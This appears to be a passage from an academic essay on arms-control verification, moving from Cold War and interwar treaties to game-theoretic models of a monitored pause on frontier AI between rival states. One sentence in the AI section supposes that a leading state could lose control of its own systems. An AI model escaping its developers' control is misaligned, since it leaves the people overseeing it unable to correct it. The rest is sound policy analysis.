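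With monitoring largely settled, the hardest disputes were about the terms. Fearon recounts that the two sides fought over how many anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems each could have and where, and even more over which offensive missiles to count and at what relative levels. The resulting interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at about 1,600 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The Americans had more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, but many senators still disliked the launcher figures. Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that future treaties not hold American forces to lower limits than Soviet ones. Better satellite monitoring could not have met this demand, because it concerned the relative size of the limits.

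The ABM talks provide better evidence, because American officials had to choose between easier verification and a possible military advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reconstructs their internal argument. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy David Packard thought American strengths in electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build, and they wanted the freedom to deploy one. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought such defences would upset the nuclear balance and wanted to ban them.

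Congress complicated Laird's plan. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase of his Safeguard system only after the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard concluded the full system had no chance for the time being, so they supported low limits to hold the Soviets to the number Congress would fund. Once Congress seemed willing to pay for more bases, they asked for unequal limits.

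| Date | American position on ABM bases |
|---|---|
| March 1969 | Laird proposes 12 American sites |
| April 1970 | One or two bases for each side, which the Soviets accept in principle |
| 1971 | Four American bases for each Soviet one, later reduced to two for one |
| May 1972 | The treaty allows two for each side |

The move from equal limits in 1970 to a four-to-one ratio in 1971 came from a change in how many bases Laird and Packard expected Congress to fund, not from anything about Soviet compliance.

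The argument over testing makes it even easier to distinguish fear of cheating from concern about relative gains. A complete ban on ABM systems would have covered tests of their components as well as deployment, and would have made secret Soviet cheating almost impossible. Laird and Packard agreed that a treaty allowing limited deployment and testing would be harder to verify. They preferred it anyway, because it let the United States continue research on a system it might deploy later. Officials concerned mainly about cheating would have preferred the complete ban.

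Concern about relative advantage did not prevent the ABM Treaty, however. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers, and they overruled the Pentagon. In 1969 Kissinger had hoped for an agreement that preserved equality at worst and "a U.S. edge at best", but he was willing to sign without the edge. SALT I therefore shows officials giving up some verification in pursuit of an advantage, but not a government refusing a verified treaty because its rival would gain more.

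### The Washington Naval Treaty

Fifty years earlier, the naval powers had reached an agreement that took their relative strength into account and needed no inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships, mainly battleships, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

The fixed ratios were unequal, but they let every government know in advance how its fleet would compare with the others if all complied. Japan had wanted seven tons for every ten American tons but accepted six. In return, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the Western Pacific. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, this gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia. If the lack of secure bases kept four-tenths of the American fleet from fighting there, the two navies would have had equal tonnage in the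 region.

This exchange is an example of the compensation that Fearon says relative-gains theorists overlook. The United States could compensate Japan without giving it more ships or money, by giving up something else that affected the balance between them. Japan also had to compare the treaty with having no treaty. American shipyards could outbuild Japan's, so a six-to-ten ratio was not necessarily worse for Japan than an unlimited naval race.

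The treaty did not provide for inspections. Battleships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in the open during construction, so spies and newspapers could follow their progress. The British Admiralty thought it clearly unnecessary to inspect ship numbers and gun sizes. It accepted that small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but expected to detect any large one. Coe and Vaynman point out that slow construction also gave other navies time to respond.

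The ratio caused more lasting trouble than verification did. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936 after failing to win equality with the United States and Britain. Battleships were no easier to hide than they had been in 1922. Japan's leaders had become unwilling to accept the lower limit, which supports Grieco's view that a government may refuse terms it expects everyone to obey. The case is weaker evidence of how often this happens, since governments chose to limit battleships partly because they could count them. The same powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, which were much harder to monitor.

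### Trade with allies and rivals

Michael Mastanduno's 1991 article *Do Relative Gains Matter?* examined American policy towards Japan's fighter aircraft, satellite and high-definition television industries. Japan was an ally that depended on American protection, but American officials worried that Japanese firms were overtaking American ones. Officials who cared only about absolute gains would have welcomed cooperation that benefited both countries.

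The Bush administration responded differently to Japan in three industries. In 1989 it reopened an agreement to develop the FSX fighter with Japan, and obtained tighter limits on the technology Japan would receive and an assurance that American firms would get about 40% of the production work. It also pressed Japan to open its government purchases of satellites to foreign suppliers. But it refused the large subsidies that American firms wanted for high-definition television. The rival and the period were the same in all three cases, so the balance of power alone cannot explain the difference. Officials' beliefs about government support for industry probably mattered too.

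Mastanduno's cases show that American officials paid attention to Japanese gains and sometimes changed an agreement because of them. The cases do not provide the evidence Fearon requires, since Mastanduno wrote, "The immediate concern was not military security, but economic well-being". Their outcomes also did not depend on whether Japan would break its promises, so they cannot show whether cheating or relative gains is generally the greater obstacle.

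Trade between military rivals is a harder test of whether states will tolerate a partner's gains. Peter Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) examined British trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. Both pairs of countries kept trading extensively while their rivalry grew. American firms were still selling oil to Japan well into 1941. If the American government had refused every exchange that might strengthen a rival, it would have stopped these sales much sooner.

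These cases weaken any general claim that rivals cannot accept each other's gains, but they are weaker evidence about a contest between only two powers. Germany had other trading partners before 1914, so restricting trade with it could have hurt British merchants without depriving Germany of much. Snidal expects relative gains to matter less in this situation. Governments can also underestimate a danger, so their decision to keep trading does not prove they were right.

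The United States reasoned differently about the Soviet bloc in the 1950s. A State Department paper on trade controls stated that the Soviet side gained a greater relative economic advantage from any East–West trade. It concluded that, on economic grounds alone, the United States could do the bloc the most harm by cutting trade as far as possible. This is explicit relative-gains reasoning about goods that need not have been weapons. But the paper qualified its conclusion because American policy also had to weigh political objectives, so even in a contest between two blocs, officials treated the rival's larger gain as one consideration among several.

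### Survey experiments

Historians can rarely find two agreements that differ only in what the partner gains, but survey researchers can create them. They hold the benefit to the respondent's own country fixed and randomly vary the benefit to the partner. If support falls when the partner gains more, the partner's gain must be the reason.

Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim used this approach in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), a survey experiment on the American public. They varied whether a trade policy helped or hurt Americans and people in the partner country. Respondents valued American gains more than foreign ones. Some of those who saw trade as a competition between countries even preferred a policy that helped Americans and hurt the partner country over one that helped both.

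In Grieco's formula, those respondents have a k above zero, but they could still accept an agreement in which both sides gain. Suppose each country gains 10 under one policy, while under another the respondent's country gains 10 and the partner loses 10. Anyone with a positive k prefers the second policy, but the first is still worth 10 to them, so they would take it over no agreement. To find out when people refuse an agreement, researchers have to offer them a choice between unequal gains and no deal.

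David Rousseau's *Motivations for Choice* (2002) had earlier found that individuals' concern about relative gains varied with the situation and with their own beliefs. This fits more easily with Powell's account than with a fixed dislike of falling behind. It also means that a result from a survey about trade may not hold for an arms limit.

People may also reject unequal gains because they think them unfair, even if they don't fear what the partner will do next. Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun examined this possibility in *Fair Share?* (2021), a study of equality and equity in American attitudes to trade. Researchers can separate fairness from fear by also varying whether the partner is an ally or a military rival, since a larger share is equally unfair in either case but more dangerous if the partner is a rival. To compare concern about relative gains with fear of cheating, they must also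 vary the chance that the partner will break the agreement.

Even a well-designed survey measures only what individuals say they would support. Officials negotiating an agreement have intelligence reports to consider, allies to reassure and generals who may testify against it. Public dislike of a partner's gains can make an agreement harder to ratify, and elected leaders may anticipate that. But officials also make calculations that survey respondents don't have to make. Laird knew the details of American missile defence, and he changed his position when he thought Congress would fund more bases.

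## What can verification change, and what does it cost?

Verification can make a breach more likely to be detected, and sooner. It does not change what each side gains when both comply, so it does not resolve a state's objection that the other side would gain more.

Inspection can also expose military secrets. Inspectors who come to count missiles see the rest of the base, and their government can use what they learn to plan an attack or direct its own arms programme. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets the transparency–security trade-off, and they consider it the main reason states so rarely limit their arms.

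### When outside intelligence is enough

In the model, two states, A and B, divide a disputed stake in every round. B can try to arm in secret, and A can respond with a build-up of its own or with war. B also chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring. If B is closed, A must rely on its own spies and satellites. If B is open, it admits inspectors, permits overflights or hands over records, which makes cheating easier to catch but may weaken B in a later conflict. Under a deal, B stops arming and A gives it a larger share of the stake in return.

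Several letters have different meanings here than in earlier sections. In particular, k is B's cost of arming, not Grieco's sensitivity coefficient. The values are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight on the next round | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one round of secret arming succeeds | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
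| k | B's cost of trying to arm for one round | 0.1 |
| V | B's payoff if the deal collapses | 6 |
| W | B's payoff once it has the new arms | 14 |
| S | What the two sides together save by having a deal | 4 |

With δ at 0.95, a stake that yields 1 point a round is worth 20 points in all. Without a deal, an arms race wastes 4 of those points and leaves A with 10 and B with 6.

If B complies, A can reward it with as much as V + S. Anything higher would leave A worse off than it would be without a deal. If B spends k on arming in secret, it gets W if the attempt succeeds and V if the attempt fails and A detects it. If the attempt fails unnoticed, B still has the deal. Comparing the two courses gives the condition for a deal without inspections:

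**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)**

The left side is the surplus S multiplied by the chance that B loses it, either because its new arms become known or because A catches a failed attempt. The right side is B's expected gain from the new arms minus the cost of trying to build them. In the example, the right side is 1.42 and the left is 0.76 + 3.04τ, so A can deter B if τ, the probability per round that outside intelligence detects a failed attempt, is at least 0.22.

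The requirement rises quickly if B can arm faster or would gain more from its new arms.

| Chance that one round of arming succeeds (λ) | B's gain from new arms (W − V) | Lowest detection chance that deters B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 47% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 62% |
| 0.4 | 12 | Even 100% is too low |

In the bottom row, one round of arming is so likely to succeed, and worth so much, that B would try it even if A were certain to notice. Coe and Vaynman rule this case out by assuming that rounds are short, so B can do little before A reacts. Their results therefore apply to arms that take a while to build, and less clearly to a breakout that a state could complete before its rival could respond.

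### Why access should remove the fear of cheating

A government can prove that a factory is empty by letting its rival inside, though it cannot easily prove that it is determined to fight. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare. If B lost nothing by being open, the two states could always find a level of inspection that supports a deal, however strong B's temptation to cheat. A slow response by A would not matter either, because A would face the same arming and respond just as slowly without a deal.

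When openness weakens B, a deal has to meet two requirements. A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B is deterred (the transparency requirement), and inspectors must not learn so much that A would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (the security requirement).

The example shows where the security requirement comes from. B can always expel the inspectors and start arming openly, which is worth about 7.5 points to it, so a deal must give B at least that much and leave A no more than 12.5 of the 20 points. If the inspectors' findings would let A get more than 12.5 points from a conflict, no division of the stake keeps both states in the deal.

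Suppose outside intelligence detects an attempt only 10% of the time, so B has to reveal more about itself, and that every further 10 percentage points of detection also gives A information that would shift some points from B to A in a conflict.

| Points moved to A for each 10 points of added detection | Lowest detection chance that deters B | Highest chance that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
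|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 27% | 60% | Yes |
| 1 | 41% | 35% | No |

The lowest chance of detection that deters B from cheating rises with B's exposure, because A demands a larger share to stay in the deal, which leaves less to reward B for complying. In the bottom row, inspections thorough enough to satisfy A are unsafe for B, although both states would prefer a verified deal to an arms race if B's other secrets were safe.

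### Refusing inspectors with nothing to hide

Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Its government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed inspectors. Outside intelligence could not confirm the suspension. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors learned of further concealment only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. American analysts came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding its programmes.

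To inspect Iraq thoroughly, inspectors would have had to search Saddam's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons programmes and protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed visits mostly at sites connected with Saddam's security.

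Senior American officials inferred cheating from a refusal of inspection, and this evidence makes that inference unsafe. It gives less support to the claim that the two governments would have reached a deal and avoided the 2003 war without the trade-off, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and would have struggled to persuade him that it would stop if he disclosed everything.

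Britain's objection to inspection between the world wars had more to do with what its ally France might learn. France wanted inspectors to check any limits on armies and air forces because it feared German rearmament. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspections might reveal that stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw how little military strength Britain had to back it.

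Inspection was feasible. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Allied officials had closely supervised German disarmament, and both the British and the French thought the system had worked. But Germany had lost the war and could not refuse. The victors rejected similar inspection of their own forces and limited only the large warships that they could monitor without it.

Coe and Vaynman also considered whether governments had chosen to limit offensive weapons, as Jervis's argument might suggest. They found little support for this in the records. Governments tended to describe the weapons they relied on most as defensive.

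### Cold War inspection proposals

In 1951 the CIA compared what the United States and the Soviet Union would learn from inspecting each other. It expected the Soviets to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of American atomic research, because they knew little about it. The United States would learn more about general matters, such as economic conditions and the quality of equipment, because Soviet society was so closed. The agency recommended limiting what inspectors could see, even though only unrestricted inspection would ensure full Soviet disclosure.

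Both governments had reason to fear inspection, although the Soviet government was usually the one that refused it. During the 1964 talks on a missile freeze, the United States publicly called for extensive inspections in both countries. Privately, its officials worried that checks on warhead-carrying vehicles would expose American designs, and they decided that inspecting some production plants would not serve American interests. Coe and Vaynman note that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame.

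The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 provides stronger evidence, because negotiators changed the proposed inspections and then reached agreement. The treaty eliminated a class of land-based missiles on mobile launchers, which could be moved at night without satellites detecting them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere, at any time. American officials later concluded that they could not accept such inspections of their own sites, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

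A narrower version of the same problem arose at a Soviet factory that produced both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the similar-looking SS-25, which it would allow. Inspecting every missile by hand would have revealed the SS-25's design. The Americans instead proposed a sensor at the factory exit that could identify a banned missile without recording details of the permitted one. They accepted that the Soviet Union might still hide some violations.

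Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspection too. They concluded that their generals were resisting it more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. This helps explain the treaty. It also suggests that officials can exaggerate the danger of espionage for their own reasons, much as others have complained about verification when their real objection was to the terms.

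Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of global military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but we cannot infer from that share how much of the spending governments could have avoided. Their argument is also hard to reconcile with the views of the American officials who, in 1955, preferred a build-up even to a verified limit. Coe and Vaynman reply that believers in military superiority should still want to obtain it at the lowest cost, which a treaty with unequal limits could allow. But the rival would have to accept those limits, and Eisenhower's officials did not expect it to.

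### Which weapons expose the most

The trade-off is worse when a weapon resembles civilian equipment, because inspectors then need closer access. It is also worse when other secrets are nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. Turning the material into weapons is a small activity that a state could carry out at many military bases and pass off as testing conventional explosives. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran accordingly provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but no monitoring of military bases.

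Inspection is easier to accept because nuclear plants are isolated, even though civilian and military plants look much alike. When West Germany discussed inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, its officials worried about industrial espionage in the nuclear field, but not about exposing their army.

Satellites and spacecraft are much harder to inspect safely. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both superpowers' armed forces relied on space systems for many tasks. When the two countries discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections would risk revealing too much about American systems.

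Changes in the weapons themselves can reduce the need for inspections. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos while space rockets flew from well-known launch centres, so American analysts could tell them apart more easily. Satellites also improved in this period, and this is the usual explanation for why SALT I succeeded after the 1964 freeze talks had failed. Because both changes made inspections less necessary, it is difficult to say how much the satellites contributed.

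A government could also make violations easier to see by restricting civilian industry. Between the world wars, governments could in theory have banned all motor vehicles. Nobody would then have had to distinguish a tractor plant from a tank plant, but the economic loss would have been enormous.

### Better monitoring can mean better spying

New technology does not always make inspection more acceptable. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article on emerging technology and arms control, sets out three questions about any new monitoring tool: whether it works without the other state's consent, whether its user can prove what it collects, and whether the other state can use similar technology to hide things.

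Small satellites photograph more places more often. They can do this with or without a treaty, so the inspected state loses nothing extra by signing. Commercial images also let a government accuse a violator without revealing its own secret sources. But wider knowledge of what satellites can see also helps violators find what they miss.

Proof of what an inspection recorded matters most once a state grants access. A fixed camera can have an agreed resolution and line of sight. A human inspector can follow an agreed route and hand over any notes, but nobody can check what the inspector remembers. Drones are even harder to check, because they can change course quickly and their owner may have to reveal secret technology to show what they recorded. Even piloted aircraft on agreed flights raised similar worries. Critics of the Open Skies Treaty claimed that Russia was using its flights to study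 American infrastructure, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in November 2020.

AI can improve monitoring from outside by helping analysts find mobile missiles in large collections of images. During inspections, however, it may make the monitored state more nervous, because software could combine a harmless-looking detail with thousands of others to reveal something sensitive. The inspecting state might also have to expose its own methods to prove what the software can extract. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* therefore predicted that AI would, on balance, make agreements less likely. That prediction came before arms inspectors had used such systems, and the effect will depend on whether engineers can build tools that both sides can examine.

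### When doubt makes inspection worthwhile

If inspection is so risky, something must explain why states accept it at some times and not at others. Vaynman offers an explanation in *Enemies in Agreement*. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when a change of leaders or public unrest makes a rival's intentions harder to judge.

Governments that already trust each other may see no need for a formal agreement. If one of them becomes less predictable, its partner may want a written deal with light reporting requirements, which Vaynman calls hedging. A government that is nearly certain its rival would cheat has no reason to negotiate. If the rival's politics shift enough to make honesty possible, the government may take a chance on an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring, which Vaynman calls risking.

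The government in an earlier example could accept up to a 65% risk of being cheated with fast monitoring, but only 35% with slow monitoring. When it is 90% sure that its rival will cheat, it refuses either way. If new leaders in the rival state reduce that estimate to 50%, the government will sign only with fast monitoring.

The INF Treaty fits this pattern. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and that doubt was a reason to ask for strong verification. But the new leaders were also less afraid of inspectors than their predecessors, so in this case we cannot separate the effect of American uncertainty from that of a real change in what Moscow wanted.

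### A relative-gains problem created by the cure for cheating

The trade-off can produce the kind of refusal that Powell described, even when the terms favour neither side and nobody has cheated. In the earlier example, two equally strong states share a prize of 100, and war would reduce each one's payoff by 10. Suppose an arms limit gives each a gain of 20, but to verify it, A's inspectors visit B's bases and learn enough to raise A's chance of winning a war from 50% to 65%. A now expects 55 from attacking, which is more than the 50 it holds. B expects 25 from that war, which is 25 less than it holds. This loss is larger than its gain of 20 from the arms limit, so B refuses the agreement.

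In this sense, inspection has turned a cheating problem into a relative-gains problem. Coe and Vaynman describe it as a commitment problem, because A cannot bind itself not to use what its inspectors learn. This problem also complicates the detection question. A state may sincerely say that it would sign if it could detect and respond to every breach, but still refuse the inspections needed to do so, because its rival would insist on the same access.

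These cases only partly fit Grieco's argument. Britain feared what France would learn about British weakness, although France was not a likely attacker. Saddam feared losing power to opponents at home. In both cases, exposure would have harmed the inspected government, but the harm did not depend on how much one treaty partner gained compared with the other.

The model also does not show that relative gains are harmless when inspection is safe. It assumes that the two states can divide the stake however they like, and that a larger share does not make either one stronger in a later conflict. Grieco's obstacle arises when those assumptions fail, so the conclusion that a deal is always possible without the trade-off does not test his argument.

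Equal access does not necessarily solve the problem either. In a version of their model where both states arm and both admit inspectors, Coe and Vaynman find that a severe trade-off for either state can prevent a deal. Each state could collect the information it wanted, expel the other's inspectors and then attack, so both might feel less safe even if they learned equal amounts about each other.

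A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state had complied would avoid this danger if both sides trusted it, but the penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Changing the method of inspection can also work. By the last stages of the INF talks, the two sides had agreed on how many missiles to eliminate but were still arguing about verification, in particular how much of each other's factories they had to see.

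## How much could a state gain by cheating on an AI limit?

A limit on frontier AI (the most capable systems developers can build) might meet both of Lipson's conditions, grave loss and late discovery, or neither. Suppose two states agree to stop training stronger systems, and one secretly continues for six months. If it gains only somewhat better software, the other state can resume its own work and recover, so discovering the cheating in the fifth month is early enough. If six months of progress lets it disable the other state's nuclear forces, the loss would be grave, and discovery in the fifth month may be too late.

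Both conditions therefore depend on how long a lead must be to be decisive. That length also determines how much time a state has to respond to a breakout (the response window).

### Would a lead of some months be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, would give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage only if its military capability jumped suddenly and the system could defeat nuclear deterrence. Rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or attack the project before it finished, and a state cannot dominate a rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

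Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead could give a state a decisive advantage. (They define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as able as the best humans in every mental field.) If AI progress came in numbered levels, they suggest, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Slow progress in robotics could also delay the manufacture of new weapons. A state that falls behind can copy the leader's advances, steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

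They accept that AI systems might speed up AI research so much that a short lead quickly becomes a long one. But progress that fast would also make it more likely that the leading state loses control of its own systems, in which case no government would hold the advantage.

Nobody has observed a lead of this kind, so both positions rest on analogies and on guesses about the pace of research. Theft makes any lead harder to keep, which reduces the gain from cheating, but it also gives a cheating state that is behind a quick way to catch up.

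### A pause between a leader and a follower

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two states could sustain a pause when each might secretly break it. In its example, the leader is six months ahead, and both states stop making their AI systems more capable but continue safety research and keep building data centres. The main danger in this example is that the follower secretly resumes capability work and overtakes the leader while the leader is still paused.

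The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If research speeds are steady and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops, then

**catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.**

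A follower that relies entirely on its own research (u = 0) catches up in six months, the same as its original lag. If diffusion supplies about 80% of its progress (u = 3.9), it needs 12 months. The result is similar in Gan's main example, where research speeds up over time. There, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower catches up in 12 months.

The payoffs Gan gives each state make cheating tempting. Survival is worth 1, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two states share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

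| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other pauses | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses and the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the victim discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both states get 1.0. A state that complies is certain to get 2.5, while one that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't discovered in time and 1.0 if it is. It therefore complies if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%.

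Suppose monitoring produces evidence of a breach at an average rate of m times a month. The chance of finding the breach within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383, so a shorter window needs more intensive monitoring. But monitoring reduces each state's benefit by 27m, and each gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

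The window starts at 12 months and shrinks because the two states' computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and so catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two states has not changed.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
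|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breach, but the burden on each state would outweigh the value of the pause. A rule that was adequate at the start can also become useless later. For example, if the follower cheats at month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, the follower has already been ahead for more than a month.

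### What lengthens or shortens the pause

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how similar the two states are.

| Change to the example | Window at the start (months) | Shortest window that supports the pause | Last month that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and both can verify it | 12.0 | 5.44 | 25.5 |
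| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | 13.79 | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.0 | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| The follower has equal computing power but is still six months behind | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer without making a breakout more attractive. It lowers the chance of catastrophe under joint restraint from 10% to 6.8%, so each state has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring. With monitoring at half the cost, the model stops applying at month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, because from then on the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating state could catch up. This does not mean that the deal breaks down at that point.

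A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months through its own research alone. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither state would pay for that much at the original price. At half the price, the required window is only 3.45 months and an agreement could begin.

If the two states are also equal in capability, one that cheats pulls ahead on the first day it cheats. Whether a pause can work then depends on how much secret progress that state needs for a decisive lead. Gan measures that progress by the number of months it would take at full speed from the start.

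| Secret progress needed for a decisive lead | Last month that supports the pause |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

Equal rivals could sustain a pause for a year or two at the original monitoring cost if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that only a long lead is decisive. They could not sustain one at all if Aschenbrenner is right that a six-month lead is decisive.

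The main example makes a strong and disputed assumption that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. Gan points out that the follower's lead might not last. Even if the leader did nothing for the full 36 months, it would be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If what mattered was reaching that point first, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

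### How far to trust the dates

Gan rightly describes the calibration as illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The share of progress that comes from diffusion follows from those judgments, and nobody has measured it. Gan chose the values for survival and control without evidence to guide them, and also chose the cost of monitoring and the chances of catastrophe in the payoffs. The main example fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the last supportable date can fall from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

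The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. If computing power grows during a pause and nothing else changes, a late breach leaves less time to respond than an early one. Under Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, inspections that are fast enough in the first year may be too slow by the third.

The model also leaves out several obstacles. It assumes that every finding is true and public, so there are no false alarms or disputed accusations. It also assumes that monitoring costs money but reveals no military secrets, which removes the transparency–security trade-off. Its payoffs also favor agreement on Lipson's first condition, because the state that complies alone gets 0.6, only slightly less than the 1.0 it would get from an open race.

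Deterring a rational state from cheating takes less monitoring than protecting its partner from a state that cheats anyway. At the 32% threshold, a state that cheats still has a 68% chance of succeeding. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, each state would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than twice what the pause is worth to it. On Gan's numbers, a government could accept about a 36% chance that its partner will cheat whatever the odds and still prefer the pause to a race. If being overtaken were worth −10 instead of 0.6, it could accept only about a 7% chance.

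Besides restarting, a state could respond to a breach with sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let a state make dangerous progress without a large data centre that others could attack. They also worry that a state might bomb the wrong site or start a wider war.

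### If racing is too dangerous to be worth winning

Katzke and Futerman dispute that a state would want to cheat on a partner it trusted. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous even for the leading state.

A rival that expects an AI project to eliminate its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. If the project succeeds, a system able to defeat every military could also destroy the state that built it, and progress fast enough to produce a decisive lead leaves little time to learn how to control the system. Even a controlled system would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country.

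Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for Jervis's Stag Hunt, in which each state races only if it expects the other to. Because neither state wants to cheat on a partner that complies, verification only has to make each confident enough that the other will comply. It doesn't have to make cheating unprofitable, so they think it "could be far from perfect".

The disagreement with Gan is about whether a state would rather break out alone or join a pause that both sides keep. A small change to Gan's inputs reverses the answer. In the table, the chance of catastrophe when only one state advances is 36% instead of 20%, and all other inputs are the same.

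| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's Dilemma (20%) | Trust dilemma (36%) |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other pauses | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| It pauses and the other breaks out | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A less decisive lead has a similar effect. If control is worth 1.5 instead of 4, with the original 20% risk, breaking out is worth 1.2 and joint restraint is worth about 1.4.

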